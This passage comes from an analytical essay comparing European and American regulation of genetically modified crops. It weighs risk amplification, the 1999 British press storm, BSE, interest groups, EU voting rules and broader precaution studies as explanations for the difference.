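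In the second stage, people and institutions interpret the information and act on it. Kasperson and colleagues proposed in 1988 that this happens through four routes. Individuals use mental shortcuts, including reliance on overall feeling, which the studies of risk and benefit ratings examined. Social and political groups take up a risk as a cause, and their members then tend to resist evidence against the group's view. Stigma leads people to avoid a place or product that they associate with a hazard. The fourth route is signal value, which is what people think an event reveals about future dangers. A train crash that kills many people may have little effect on policy, because people think they understand trains. A small accident in a nuclear reactor or a recombinant DNA laboratory (the researchers' own example) may cause great concern if people conclude that nobody is in control.

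The table gives their examples of events with potentially high signal value.

| Event | What people may conclude |
|---|---|
| A report says that industrial gases are depleting the ozone layer | A new and possibly catastrophic risk has appeared |
| Regulators or company officials resign on grounds of conscience | The managers are hiding the risks |
| Chemicals spread beyond a hazardous waste site | The managers have lost control |
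| Scientists dispute the validity of a health study | The experts do not understand the hazard |
| Regulators say that a contaminant in the water is a very low risk compared with others | The managers do not care who gets hurt, or do not understand long-term effects |

In the last example, the officials mean to reassure people and may well be right about the contaminant, but they cause alarm because people take their comparison as a sign of indifference.

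These responses have consequences, such as lost sales, higher insurance costs, political pressure and new regulation. People notice those too, so the effects ripple outwards. When Switzerland recalled and burned 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacterial contamination, rival French cheesemakers were at first delighted. Then worldwide consumption of the cheese, whoever made it, fell by more than 25%. Ripple effects can also increase the physical danger. After Three Mile Island, operators around the world shut down and restarted their reactors more often for safety checks, although shutdown and restart are by far the riskiest phases of operation.

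In this framework, regulation is one of many ripple effects, and it can cause new ones. This fits the finding from British focus groups that people took supermarkets' withdrawal of GM ingredients as proof that the food had been unsafe.

### Risks that draw little concern

Attenuation is the opposite of amplification. Kasperson and colleagues gave the example of indoor radon, a radioactive gas that seeps from the ground into houses and can cause lung cancer. The hazard was well documented, yet the public took little interest in it. The framework suggests this is partly because radon rarely causes an event that a newspaper could report, nobody releases it on purpose or can be blamed for it, and people breathe it in the familiar setting of their homes. As a result, stations have little reason to pass the signal on.

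The response to opioids in the United States shows that the same risk can be played down first and amplified later. In a study summarised in the 2022 review, Cantor and others traced warning signs about these addictive painkillers. The signs grew stronger before 2011, but the public response stayed muted, and the problem grew into a national health emergency. After 2011, media attention increased and people looked for someone to hold accountable. Cantor and others found the framework useful for organising this history, but they could not use it to judge whether society's response was appropriate. It also covered little about economic incentives, which they thought socioeconomic theory handled better. This second limitation matters for GM crops too, since firms also had money at stake in how the public saw the risk.

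Anyone who says a risk has drawn too much or too little concern must have some idea of the right amount. Steve Rayner and Arie Rip, two scholars of risk and technology, criticised the framework on this point. Rayner argued that it treats the experts' estimate as the real risk and everything afterwards as distortion. The 1988 paper explicitly denies that there is a "true" risk and a "distorted" one. It suggests that amplification can correct a technical assessment that omits real costs, such as lost confidence in institutions. But its opening puzzle, why relatively minor risks cause so much concern, makes sense only if the experts' estimate is the baseline.

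Busby and Duckett replied by giving up the baseline. They proposed studying how people come to hold views about a risk that others dispute, and how each group reacts to the others' reactions. For example, officials who see the public panicking become more soothing, which makes the public more suspicious. This answers Rayner's criticism, but it means a researcher can no longer say that people neglect radon, only that some people worry about it more than others do. The weaker version is enough for GM crops, because researchers can explain why similar scientific advice reassured Americans more than Europeans without settling whether the scientists were right.

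### A comparison of 128 hazards

Most studies that use the framework describe a single controversy. An exception is *The Social Amplification of Risk: Theoretical Foundations and Empirical Applications* (1992), in which Renn, Burns and others studied 128 hazard events in the United States. They compared the physical damage, the amount of press coverage, how ordinary people perceived each event, how the public responded, and the social, economic and political impact.

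Perceptions and public responses accounted for about as much of the wider impact as physical damage did. This supports the framework's central claim, since an estimate of physical damage alone would have missed much of the impact. Perceptions and responses also depended more on how many people the event had exposed than on how many it had hurt. This may help explain the reaction to unlabelled GM soybeans, which potentially exposed almost everyone who ate processed food but had not demonstrably hurt anyone.

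The study also counts against the cruder idea that journalists invent risks, because press coverage rose roughly in line with physical damage. But it measured correlations across past events, so it cannot show whether coverage caused the impact or whether something alarming about the event caused both. Many of the ratings came from panels of experts and students.

### The British press storm of 1999

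Until 1996 British shoppers showed little hostility to GM food. They bought vegetarian cheese made with an enzyme from GM yeast, and in 1995 and 1996 two supermarket chains introduced GM tomato paste, which also sold without much trouble. By 1999 GM food was the country's leading news story. Durant and Lindsey (2000), in *The 'Great GM Food Debate'*, analysed how eleven national newspapers and four broadcast programmes covered the subject between 8 January and 8 June 1999. A House of Lords committee commissioned the study, and Parliament's science office published it.

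The controversy began with Arpad Pusztai, a food scientist at the Rowett Institute. In a television documentary in August 1998, he said that GM potatoes had damaged the immune systems of rats. Other scientists had not yet reviewed his results, and the institute suspended him. On 12 February 1999 the *Guardian* printed a letter supporting him from about twenty scientists, and an editorial calling for a moratorium on GM food. An environmental organisation had arranged the letter. The *Independent* declared him vindicated, although his work was still unpublished. The Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, reviewed the work that June and judged it flawed.

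For the next eight to ten days, GM food led the news in the press and broadcasting. The coverage had all the properties that Kasperson and colleagues had listed. It was extensive, and it showed scientists disagreeing. Other researchers held a press conference to ask for an independent evaluation of Pusztai's results, and the *Independent* ran an extremely critical review of them. One *Express* headline read "Mutant crops could kill you". The phrase "Frankenstein food" linked soybeans and tomato paste with a scientist who loses control of what he has made.

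Party politics helped amplify concern about genetically modified crops. The leader of the opposition called for a moratorium and the prime minister, Tony Blair, refused, which ended a long-standing agreement between the parties on biotechnology. Political correspondents wrote about a third of the news articles, while specialist science and technology reporters never wrote more than 15%. For many journalists, the story was about whether the government could be trusted, and scientists had no special authority on that question.

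Durant and Lindsey found that a paper's coverage depended on whether it had decided to campaign, although some participants in the debate blamed the tabloids for sensational reporting. On the same day, the *Daily Mirror* headlined a story "The Prime Monster" and the *Daily Telegraph* reported that Blair had given GM foods his blessing. Before February, about a third of the articles on GM food in campaigning papers were commentary, while the other papers published no commentary on it. The *Daily Mail* and the *Express*, fierce rivals for readers, competed to champion what they took to be their readers' concerns.

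Other stations sent the opposite signal. In January the government's advisory committee reported no evidence that GM crops would endanger British wildlife, and a House of Lords committee said that the benefits of GM food greatly outweighed the risks. Neither calmed the press, and Blair's assurance that GM food was safe prompted the *Mirror*'s "Prime Monster" headline. Much as in the example of the regulator and the drinking water, the attempt to reassure people itself became a source of alarm.

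Newspapers cannot amplify whatever they like, however. Some years before the GM campaigns, the *Sunday Times* campaigned alone against the accepted scientific explanation of AIDS, without success. Durant and Lindsey argue that the GM campaigns worked because public concern had been growing since 1996 while government and industry carried on as before. In their view, the press and the public made each other bolder, but neither drove the other.

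Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, paid for a separate study of risk reporting in the same months. In HSE's *Social amplification of risk* (2001), Petts, Horlick-Jones and Murdock rejected the idea that the public passively absorbs what experts and journalists say. They found that people used the media in sophisticated ways, combining news reports with their own experience and what they already knew. They concluded that the framework raised useful questions but "fails to provide a coherent and full understanding" of how the media affect their audiences. This criticism is fair when applied to the electronic metaphor, in which a signal travels from one transmitter to a receiver, but less so when applied to the 1988 paper's claim that every recipient is also a station, which allows for readers who select and argue.

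### What the coverage did to opinion

Researchers can rarely test the framework directly, because they need measurements of opinion from before a scare that nobody expected. *The media and genetically modified foods* (Frewer, Miles and Marsh, 2002) reports British attitudes measured before, during and after the spring 1999 coverage. As the framework implies, people thought GM food riskier when coverage increased and less risky when it subsided. Trust in the regulators responsible for protecting the public did not change. Perceived benefit fell and did not recover, and the paper describes it as apparently "permanently depressed".

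Without a comparison group, it is hard to separate the newspapers' effect on perceived risk from that of other events in those months, such as supermarkets withdrawing GM products. "Permanently" can also mean only that a change lasted until the last round of questions. Even so, the three results do not fit a simple account in which the media raise fear and fear leads to rules. Perceived risk came back down, while the EU went on to write stricter rules. If regulation simply followed perceived risk, politicians should have lost interest by 2001.

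The lasting damage was to perceived benefit, which may matter more. *GM foods and the misperception of risk perception* (Gaskell, Allum and colleagues, 2004) used answers from 4,524 people in the 1999 Eurobarometer who had a clear view on whether GM food would benefit many people and whether it posed risks to future generations.

| Opinion of GM food | Share of these people | Share of the group who would encourage GM food |
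|---|---|---|
| Benefits and risks | 18% | 52% |
| Benefits, no risks | 14% | 81% |
| Risks, no benefits | 62% | 17% |
| Neither | 6% | 27% |

Perceived risk mattered most to people who also saw a benefit. Among those who strongly agreed that GM food would bring benefits, predicted support differed by about 0.7 points between the most and least worried, compared with only about 0.3 among those who saw no benefit. Gaskell and colleagues concluded that many Europeans had stopped considering the matter once they decided the food was no use to them, so assurances of safety were nearly irrelevant. They were cautious about this explanation because they had developed it after seeing the data and had not separately measured how much weight people gave to risk and to benefit.

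This looks like evidence against the amplification account, which is mainly about risk. Gaskell and colleagues considered whether campaigners and the media could have persuaded people that GM food had no benefits. They thought it possible but noted that mobile phone use grew every year despite frequent reports that phones might damage the brain. People could see for themselves that phones were useful, and nobody had to own one. But the results from Britain suggest that bad publicity can destroy people's belief in a benefit they have only been promised. Amplification may therefore have worked in Europe mainly by making GM food look pointless. The 2022 review notes that researchers have rarely asked whether benefits, as well as risks, can be amplified or attenuated.

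Fear of GM food later declined across Europe. *The more favorable attitude of the citizens toward GMOs* reports that the share of Europeans worried about GM ingredients was 63% in 2005, 66% in 2010 and 27% in 2019. Part of the drop after 2010 may come from a change in how interviewers asked the question, but the share who named GM farming as an environmental worry also fell, from 30% in 2002 to 19% in 2011. The main rules stayed in place throughout. Amplification can explain how a demand for rules arises, but something like lock-in is needed to explain why the rules outlast the demand.

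### Mad cow disease as a ripple

In March 1996 the British health minister, Stephen Dorrell, announced that doctors had identified a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain illness, and that its most likely source was beef from cattle with bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease. The announcement started a bitter debate about how the government had handled BSE over the previous decade. According to the Amplification account, later hostility to GM food came partly from that crisis, because people had learned to distrust official assurances about food.

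There is some direct evidence that people connected GM food with BSE. In January 1999, before the storm, a quarter of British newspaper articles on GM food also mentioned BSE or a related term. During the storm, a BBC science correspondent told radio listeners that advocates of the technology considered GM food different from BSE because scientists knew a lot about what food contains. The presenter, John Humphrys, answered, "Well, they told us that about BSE". Durant and Lindsey also describe a government so anxious to restore confidence in food safety after BSE that it was unusually sensitive to press criticism in 1999.

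Cox and others found a similar ripple in British workshops on removing carbon dioxide from the air, in a study that the 2022 review summarises. Participants brought up fracking, the controversial method of extracting gas from rock, and the phrase "but they told us it was safe" recurred in the discussions. Their distrust of fracking had spread to an unrelated technology, although both involved official promises about something underground or in the air that few people could check.

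The newspaper evidence for the role of BSE is weaker than Durant and Lindsey suggest when they say it "strongly confirms" that role. Even in January, only a quarter of the articles mentioned the disease, and over the whole period 13% did, the same share that mentioned organic food. A journalist's comparison of GM food with BSE also does not show why readers disliked GM food.

Timing is a bigger problem, because unlabelled American soybeans arrived a few months after Dorrell's 1996 announcement, so any later change in opinion could be due to either. The soybeans could have caused opposition even without BSE, because shoppers who had accepted clearly labelled tomato paste now had no way to avoid GM ingredients. British opinion was still cautiously favourable in 1996 and became hostile only over the next three years.

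*Exploring the GMO narrative through labeling* states that BSE "irreparably damaged" the public's relationship with food safety bodies. Frewer and colleagues found that the 1999 storm did not reduce trust in regulators. This could mean either that trust was sturdy or that BSE had already reduced it.

BSE cannot explain why Greeks and Austrians objected to GM food so much more than the British did. If BSE had caused the hostility, Britain should have been the most hostile country, since the crisis began there and most of the victims were British. But among people with one of the three common sets of opinions, 53% of Britons opposed GM food in 1999, the same as the EU average, compared with 81% of Greeks and 70% of Austrians. BSE also frightened people outside Britain, so it may have raised opposition everywhere.

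### Opinion and rules in fifteen countries

Under the amplification account, regulation responds to risks as society has amplified or played them down, so governments with more worried publics should have demanded stricter rules. The table lists Gaskell's 1999 figures alongside what each government did at the ministers' meeting in June 1999. The figures cover only people who held one of the three common sets of opinions, and the averages weight each country equally.

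| Position in June 1999 | Share opposed to GM food, by country | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Would have new authorisations suspended | Greece 81%, Luxembourg 70%, Denmark 65%, France 65%, Italy 51% | 66% |
| Would authorise nothing until safety was demonstrated | Austria 70%, Sweden 59%, Belgium 53%, Germany 51%, Finland 31%, Spain 30%, Netherlands 25% | 46% |
| Signed neither statement | United Kingdom 53%, Portugal 45%, Ireland 44% | 47% |

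The five governments that pressed for a suspension tended to have more hostile publics. But the governments of Finland, Spain and the Netherlands, the three countries with the least opposition, also promised to authorise nothing, while Britain signed neither statement despite intense controversy in its press. The survey interviews took place in November 1999, after the meeting, according to Allum, Bauer and colleagues in *Biotechnology and the European public*, so in some countries the government's stance may have influenced opinion.

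The British controversy also came too late to have started the European halt. EU approvals had stopped ten months before the *Guardian* printed its letter, and the first national bans came even earlier. The most visible effect in Britain was commercial. Marks & Spencer dropped GM ingredients in March 1999, followed by Sainsbury's, Safeway and Tesco. The government tightened regulation in many areas but did not join the countries asking for a suspension.

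National campaigns may have mattered more than any influence from abroad. In 1996 Greece ranked fifth of fifteen countries in support for biotechnology in general, but by 1999 it ranked last. Gaskell thinks this may be the result of an intensive campaign that led to supermarket boycotts. Germany rose from fourteenth to eighth as its government increased support for the industry and relaxed some policies. Both changes fit the idea that stations within a country can amplify or weaken a signal, although campaigners may also choose countries where they expect to succeed.

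The American half of the comparison is harder to test. In the same survey, 69% of Americans agreed that GM food was useful, compared with 46% of Europeans. If the amplification account is right, American stations must have weakened the risk signal, and the FDA's decision to treat GM food much like any other food may have helped. But this explanation was constructed after the fact. According to the 2022 review, most research using the framework is about amplification, although attenuation is just as common.

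Kasperson and colleagues designed the framework in 1988 to explain why some hazards alarm people more than others. The case of GM crops raises a different question, which is why the same hazard alarmed some countries more than others. *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?* (Clahsen, van Kamp and colleagues, 2018) includes social amplification among eight possible explanations for such differences, along with differences in national culture and in how experts interpret the evidence. The framework can accommodate all of these, because a culture or a committee of experts can be part of what alters a signal, so it is hard for any difference between countries to count as evidence against it.

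### Explaining and forecasting

In 1988 the researchers left open whether a full theory of amplification could predict public reactions. In 2022 Kasperson and colleagues called their work "a conceptual framework and not a theory" and wrote that it did not predict social outcomes. Some critics say that it can therefore only describe controversies after they have happened. They argue that a researcher can call growing concern amplification and fading concern attenuation, so no outcome could show that the framework is wrong. Defenders reply that even without making predictions, the framework can help researchers decide what to look for and form hypotheses to test, and help agencies communicate better.

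The reply is reasonable, but most of the testing remains to be done. The 1988 paper named the properties that amplify information, but according to the 2022 review, nobody examined them in any depth until a recent study of offshore wind farms. HSE's *The impact of social amplification of risk on risk communication* (2001) records that more than a decade after the framework appeared, the HSE was still paying researchers to derive testable hypotheses about what triggers amplification. The main evidence that coverage changes perceptions of GM food comes from one country during one spring.

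The British case suggests what a modest forecast might look like. Durant and Lindsey write that by the end of 1998, GM ingredients had spread through the food supply under unclear labelling rules, opponents had organised, and both public worry and press interest had grown. They think the letter about Pusztai only set off the storm, and that some other event might have done so just as well. An observer in December 1998 might therefore have expected a storm without knowing what would start it. But Durant and Lindsey identified these conditions after the storm. A real test would also need cases where the same conditions were present but the newspapers lost interest after a day.

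## The view that interests and institutions decide, not the order of events

The Order and Amplification accounts both begin with what ordinary people noticed about GM crops. The Interest account begins with who would make or lose money, and the Institution account begins with who could approve a crop and who could stop one. In its purest form, either of these last two accounts could explain Europe's strict rules even if Europeans had heard about the benefits first.

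### A larger industry in America

In 2000 Diahanna Lynch, a political scientist, and David Vogel, of the University of California's business school, presented a paper on why Europe and the United States treated GM food differently. Just Food, a trade news site, reported the figures they cited for the biotechnology industry in 1996–97.

| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | About 1,300 | 485 |
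| Employees | 153,000 | 39,000 |
| Revenue | $18.6 billion | $3.1 billion |

American firms took in six times as much money and employed almost four times as many people. The main companies behind GM crops were also based in the United States or in Switzerland, which is outside the EU. An American politician who obstructed the crops would therefore anger a large domestic industry, while a European politician would mostly anger foreign companies.

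These figures are weaker evidence than they look. They cover biotechnology companies in general, including makers of medicines with no stake in maize. Regulation may also have affected the size of the industry by 1996, because the EU had required consent for releasing GM organisms since 1990.

The weakness of European industry may help explain the 1990 directive, but not why European policy turned against GM crops just as the industry was getting stronger. Skogstad's *Constructing a Transnational Policy Paradigm in the European Union* (2011) describes the industry as too weak and badly organised to stop the directive. A few years later it was lobbying more effectively, and the Commission was trying to streamline approvals. In 1997 the EU adopted a regulation on novel foods that came close to the American approach. If a GM food was "substantially equivalent" to an existing one, its manufacturer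 could submit a scientific justification in place of a full risk assessment. The industry won this concession in the same year that the first national bans began.

### Who could gain from keeping GM crops out

The economists Gregory Graff, Gal Hochman and David Zilberman pointed to European pesticide companies as beneficiaries of restrictions on GM crops. Insect-resistant crops reduce sales of insecticide, and glyphosate-tolerant crops reduce sales of other weedkillers. European chemical companies sold plenty of both and lagged behind their American rivals in plant biotechnology, so slower adoption of GM crops would have protected their existing sales.

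The behaviour of these companies gives the argument only limited support. Zeneca, AgrEvo and Rhône-Poulenc, all European, were developing GM crops themselves, and European biotechnology firms asked for the lightest regulation they could get. The managers Tait interviewed did accept strict oversight at first, but they did so because they thought it would reassure the public. Companies that sold pesticides may have lobbied half-heartedly for GM crops, but it is hard to find evidence that they held back.

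The trade economists Kym Anderson and Lee Ann Jackson made a comparable argument about farmers. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a tonne of maize costs 100 euros to grow everywhere and sells for 100. A new seed cuts the cost to 90 on large American farms but only to 96 on smaller European ones. As farmers adopt it and grow more, the price falls to 93. American farmers now make 3 euros a tonne and European farmers lose 3, even though both use the better seed. If Europe keeps out both the seed and the foreign grain, its price stays at 100 and its farmers break even.

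This only works if the ban keeps out cheap foreign grain that would otherwise compete with European crops. It did not keep out soybeans, because Europe grew only 6 to 12% of the soybeans it used in the late 1990s, allowed imports of GM ones, and had livestock farmers who wanted cheap feed. European rules did restrict American maize, whose share of EU maize imports fell from 86% in 1995 to 12% in 1999. But Europe already grew nearly all the maize it needed, so there was little competition to remove.

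France has a powerful farm lobby, and its government at first supported GM crops. In 1996 the agriculture ministry approved an insect-resistant maize with the backing of the seed industry and the main farmers' union. Bernauer's *Genes, Trade, and Regulation* (2003) considered and rejected protectionism, a favourite explanation among American critics of the EU. The Anderson and Jackson argument may still explain why few European farmers fought hard against the restrictions, since many had little to lose from them.

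### Why supermarkets moved first

Bernauer's own explanation centres on food manufacturers and retailers, which neither made nor planted GM seed. Campaigners could do a great deal of harm to a supermarket because its customers could easily shop elsewhere, but they could do little direct harm to seed companies, which did not sell to shoppers.

Supermarkets also had almost nothing to gain from GM ingredients. Bernauer cites a 1999 estimate by Nelson and others that soybean prices would fall by 1.7% if farmers everywhere switched to GM varieties. Suppose, for illustration, that soybean ingredients make up 2% of the cost of a ready meal. The supermarket would then save about 0.03% of the meal's cost, or less than a tenth of a penny on a meal that costs it £2. A chain that lost even a few customers over GM food would be worse off.

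Food retailing was more concentrated in Europe than in the United States, so campaigners who persuaded a few chains could change what a large share of shoppers found on the shelves. Bernauer argues that this pressure turned retailers and food manufacturers into supporters of stricter regulation. They also had a practical reason to support it, because a law that makes every supplier keep records helps a chain that has promised food without GM ingredients know what it is buying and keep its promise.

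Private decisions of this kind could restrict trade without a legal requirement. The US government blamed EU regulation for the fall in American exports of seeds and grain after 1997. Levidow (2001) suggests in *Unsound Science?* that the real reasons may have included high American prices and the supermarkets' decision to exclude GM ingredients. Once the EU required labels, most manufacturers changed their recipes to avoid them.

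In the United States, seed companies, farmers, food manufacturers and retailers mostly stayed on the same side. StarLink, a GM maize approved only for animal feed, turned up in food in 2000, and some farmers blamed biotechnology firms for putting their exports at risk. Bernauer thinks increased government subsidies eased this quarrel by offsetting some of the farmers' losses.

### Did campaigners serve vested interests or beat them?

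Wilson's argument about organised losers and scattered winners implies that the seed companies should have won. Instead, the companies that had invested most in the technology lost, even though the American government and much of the European Commission supported them. In 1998 Monsanto also spent $1.6 million on advertising in Britain and France, but the share of surveyed British consumers with a negative opinion of GM organisms rose from 44% before the campaign to 51% afterwards.

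Bernauer attributes the campaigners' success to public outrage, low trust in regulators, and a European system that gave them many places to apply pressure. The campaigners could separate the seed companies from their customers, so they did not need to be richer than the companies. This is nearly the opposite of the claim that environmental groups were a respectable front for protectionist farmers or chemical firms.

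In the negotiations over labelling, campaigners and industry accepted the same compromise for different reasons. According to Skogstad, who interviewed people involved, Greenpeace recognised that it could not get an outright ban on GM products but could achieve much the same result if every product had to carry a label. The biotechnology industry had learned that it could not dismiss the public's worries, and accepted labels to get approvals moving again. Hardly any labelled food reached the shops, so Greenpeace had predicted the effect of labelling better than the industry had.

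If retailers turned against GM food because they feared their customers' reaction, however, their interests depended on public hostility. The Interest account is then incomplete without the Order account or the Amplification account to explain that hostility. The versions of the Interest account that do not rely on public opinion, about pesticide sales and protected farmers, have the weakest evidence.

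### How a minority of governments could block a crop

The Institution account is more convincing on the halt in approvals. A disputed crop went to the committee of national representatives, where approval required 62 of 87 votes. Germany, France, Italy and Britain had ten votes each, Spain had eight, and the other ten countries had between two and five. Any group of governments with 26 votes could therefore prevent approval. Only votes in favour counted towards the 62, so abstaining had the same effect as voting no.

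France and Italy together had 20 votes. Greece's five brought the total to 25, one short of a blocking minority. If Luxembourg added its two votes, only 60 would remain, too few to pass the draft. These four governments could therefore block it without Denmark, the fifth government that wanted a suspension in June 1999.

Blocking an approval did not reject the crop. The draft went next to the ministers, who could approve it with the same 62 votes but could change it only if all fifteen agreed. If they did neither within three months, the Commission was to adopt its own draft, as it did with the Swiss company's maize. Only France voted for the maize, but its vote was enough to prevent a unanimous decision against it.

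Under the rules, then, deadlock favoured the company, but the Commission had to be willing to overrule most of the governments it worked with. Skogstad identifies the Commission's approvals of GM soybeans and maize, against the wishes of member states, as the immediate reason the system lost its legitimacy. The Commission had acted legally and on scientific advice, yet several governments responded with national bans, and others supported them by refusing to operate the approval system.

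Governments remained divided after approvals resumed in 2004. Skogstad reports that the Commission was again approving GM imports on the advice of the EU's food safety authority, without the support of a qualified majority of governments. Much the same split had led to a halt in 1999, because that time the Commission did not use its power.

### Why the strictest countries pulled the others up

Bernauer also asks why EU rules moved towards the preferences of the most cautious members instead of a compromise. He calls his answer "ratcheting up". Goods are supposed to move freely between member states, but if Austria banned a GM maize that Spain allowed, the grain could not. The EU could restore free movement by forcing Austria to accept the maize or by tightening the rules for everyone. The public in about half the member states strongly supported strict regulation, so forcing those states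 to relax their rules was politically impossible. Governments that favoured GM crops gave way because they thought a divided market would be worse for them than a strict rule. They faced the same choice when the next country demanded stricter rules. The blocking minority then made the stricter rules hard to relax.

The same pressure had produced the 1990 directive. Denmark and Germany had begun to regulate biotechnology on their own, which threatened to divide the market. The Commission's environment department took charge of the legislation, whereas in the United States the food and agriculture agencies led. The European Parliament also had leverage, because governments could override its rejection of a law only if they were unanimous. A proposed five-year ban on the sale of certain genetically engineered products failed in the Parliament by one vote.

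This early history is hard to explain with the Order account. European and American policies were similar in the mid-1980s but were already diverging by 1990, before European shoppers had seen any alleged harm or any benefit from GM food. Shoppers' reactions cannot explain the 1990 law, although they may explain why governments later applied it so strictly.

American institutions worked against a similar ratchet. Three federal bodies made most of the decisions, and states had little legal power to impose stricter rules. Bernauer thought a large state might one day require labels and so push farmers elsewhere to meet its standard, but he didn't expect this soon. He thought American rules were permissive mainly because public opinion was favourable and campaigns were weak, and that the federal system was an additional barrier to stricter rules.

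### Two ways of treating uncertainty

Officials also differ in how they act when a product's long-term effects are unknown. In the WTO dispute, the United States described genetic modification as the most precise in a long line of techniques for improving plants, with a proven safety record. The EU argued that the technique was new and its long-term consequences relatively unknown. Skogstad treats these as rival ways of defining the subject, and does not think more data alone would have settled the dispute. Both sides could cite scientists. Which view became law depended on who held key positions and how well each argument fitted wider values, such as the growing concern for the environment in European politics.

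Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law, described the science that regulators use as a mixture of evidence and social and political judgement. Skogstad and Levidow both draw on her work, and Levidow applies this idea to Bt maize, an insect-resistant crop that both the United States and the EU approved for planting.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) approved the maize on the basis that it would replace insecticide sprays. Critics replied that farmers had been spraying only 5 to 10% of maize fields, so the maize would replace little spraying. They also warned that insects would become resistant to Bt, which organic farmers use as a spray. The approval was for a limited period, and companies asked farmers to plant "refuges" of ordinary maize. Insects that Bt can still kill survive there and breed with any resistant ones, which slows the spread of resistance. When laboratory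 studies suggested that resistance could develop faster than expected, the agency required larger refuges in some regions. Scientists, companies and campaigners argued about the evidence at open meetings of the agency's advisory panel.

American officials thus responded to doubts by placing conditions on a crop that farmers were already growing, while European officials cited similar doubts to delay consent or ban a crop. After public protests, France and Britain began to include the effects of farming practice in their risk assessments, so they had more questions to answer before a crop could go ahead. This is another example of lock-in, because few European farms could supply the evidence that regulators were waiting for.

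Levidow does not regard these standards of evidence as fixed national habits. American regulators also tightened their demands under pressure, and in 1999 a laboratory study suggesting that Bt maize harmed monarch butterfly larvae set off a national debate. Focus groups in Europe and the United States raised similar worries about unknown long-term effects. In his view, the larger difference was that Europeans connected GM crops with an argument about what farming should be like, while American campaigners concentrated on specific risks.

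### Europe's turn towards caution

Vogel (2003), in *The politics of risk regulation in Europe and the United States*, treats GM crops as part of a much broader change in risk regulation. He argues that from the 1960s to the mid-1980s, the United States was often more cautious than Europe. American regulators banned most uses of the pesticides aldrin and dieldrin because they considered them a cancer risk, while British authorities examined the same studies and imposed no restrictions. American officials also took much longer to approve medicines. Of fourteen significant new drugs followed in a government study, thirteen were available in Europe years before they reached American patients.

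According to Vogel, Europe and the United States have switched positions in several important areas since the mid-1980s. Political support for strict regulation grew in Europe and, from the early 1990s, declined in the United States. The Scholars Strategy Network, an organisation of American academics, describes the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990 as the last major US environmental law of the period, and attributes this to the Republicans' sharp move to the right afterwards. In 1995 Sweden, Finland and Austria joined the EU and strengthened its environmentally minded bloc. In 1997 Austria banned a GM maize that the EU had approved.

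Vogel's argument would explain why American and European officials gave different answers to the same question about GM crops, and why they might have given the opposite answers twenty years earlier. It also undermines explanations based on a permanent European dislike of risk. But it does not exclude timing, which Lynch and Vogel listed among the causes. They described the mad cow crisis as opening a "political window", with no American parallel, for opponents of new food technology.

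### What happens when the comparison covers many risks

Vogel chose the cases he used to support his argument. Wiener and Rogers (2002), in *Comparing precaution in the United States and Europe*, objected that other cases give a different picture. They agreed that Europe was stricter on GM crops, hormones in beef, guns and climate change, but found the United States stricter on nuclear energy, cigarettes, fine particles in the air and the approval of new medicines.

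Their most striking comparison concerns beef. The EU banned American beef from cattle treated with growth hormones, but the United States banned cattle and some beef products from Britain in 1989, seven years before the EU acted against British beef. In 1999 the FDA told American blood banks to turn away anyone who had spent more than six months in Britain between 1980 and 1996, in case mad cow disease could spread through blood. Nobody had documented such a case in humans, and the rule could reduce the number of eligible donors by about 2%. France decided against a similar rule, even though an earlier scandal over HIV in donated blood had led to the conviction of French officials.

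Wiener and Rogers then examined five possible explanations: a reasoned judgement about each risk, political systems, public perceptions, protectionism and legal systems. None fitted the whole pattern. For example, Americans injured by a product can often sue for large sums, which might make advance approval seem less necessary. But most US states protected blood banks from such lawsuits, which may be one reason the FDA was so strict about blood.

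To avoid hand-picking cases, Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005), in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*, compiled 2,878 distinct risks from 252 publications and drew 100 at random. Two researchers compared European and US rules on each risk for every year from 1970 to 2004. A year scored +1 if Europe was stricter, −1 if the United States was, and 0 if they were equal or the researchers could not tell. The researchers gave less weight to scores they were less confident in.

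The average over all risks and years was +0.04 with these weights and −0.02 without them. The difference from zero was not statistically significant in either case. The table shows how the unweighted comparisons changed over time.

| Pattern between 1970 and 2004 | Number of risks |
|---|---|
| Equally strict throughout | 33 |
| Europe stricter throughout | 11 |
| United States stricter throughout | 9 |
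| Shift towards Europe being stricter | 21 |
| Shift towards the United States being stricter | 14 |
| Back and forth, or another pattern | 12 |

Europe became slightly stricter relative to the United States after about 1990, but the change was equivalent to reversing their positions on only three to six of every hundred risks. The complete reversal Vogel described, from a stricter United States to a stricter Europe, occurred in five cases.

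Some features of the method make differences harder to detect. The researchers scored a tie when they lacked information, and for 12 of the 33 ties they found nothing about the rules. They counted a small difference the same as a huge one, and a trivial risk the same as a deadly one. They also compared written rules, not enforcement, so the comparison could miss the European halt on GM crops, which began while the main statute stayed the same.

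Vogel replied that he was interested only in important risks to health and safety that businesses cause. Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues (2013) therefore re-examined the sample in *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants* and judged that businesses helped cause at least 80 of the 100 risks. All five reversals were among these, so counting only these risks raised the reversals' share only from 5% to 6%. On importance, they pointed out that tobacco and fine particles do enormous damage to health, and that the United States had been stricter on both since 1990. Their reply is a good answer to the claim that Europe became more cautious in general, but it does not show that Vogel was wrong about the cases he studied. Both sides agree that Europe was stricter on GM food.

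Europe was not more cautious than the United States about most things, so an explanation of its caution about GM crops has to include something particular to those crops in Europe. The consent procedure for GM organisms, the supermarkets' exposure to campaigns and the lack of a visible benefit for shoppers are better candidates than the precautionary principle in the EU treaties, strong Green parties or general distrust of officials. Europe already had the last three when it accepted blood donors whom the FDA refused, so they are poor explanations on their own.

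The GM crops case also became famous because it was extreme, so an explanation that fits it perfectly may fit little else. Among a hundred comparisons, a few are likely to show very large differences, partly because several unrelated causes happened to push in the same direction. The 100 risks would be useful for testing the Order account, by checking whether governments wrote stricter rules when people noticed the harm before the benefit. But Hammitt and colleagues did not record when people first became aware of each risk, so someone would have to collect those dates first.

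## Which view the record of genetically modified crops supports

All four accounts can explain why Europe was stricter than the United States about GM crops, because their supporters developed them largely with that contrast in mind. The accounts disagree more about whether strict laws arise only after an alarm, whether an alarm always leads to a strict law, which other countries are likely to be strict, and what ends a precautionary regime.

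### A law that came before the alarm

The Order and Amplification accounts predict that a strict law follows a widely noticed harm. On the Institution account, governments can write a strict law for their own reasons, and a later alarm changes how they apply it. The Interest account predicts that rules tighten when more people would gain from keeping the crops out.

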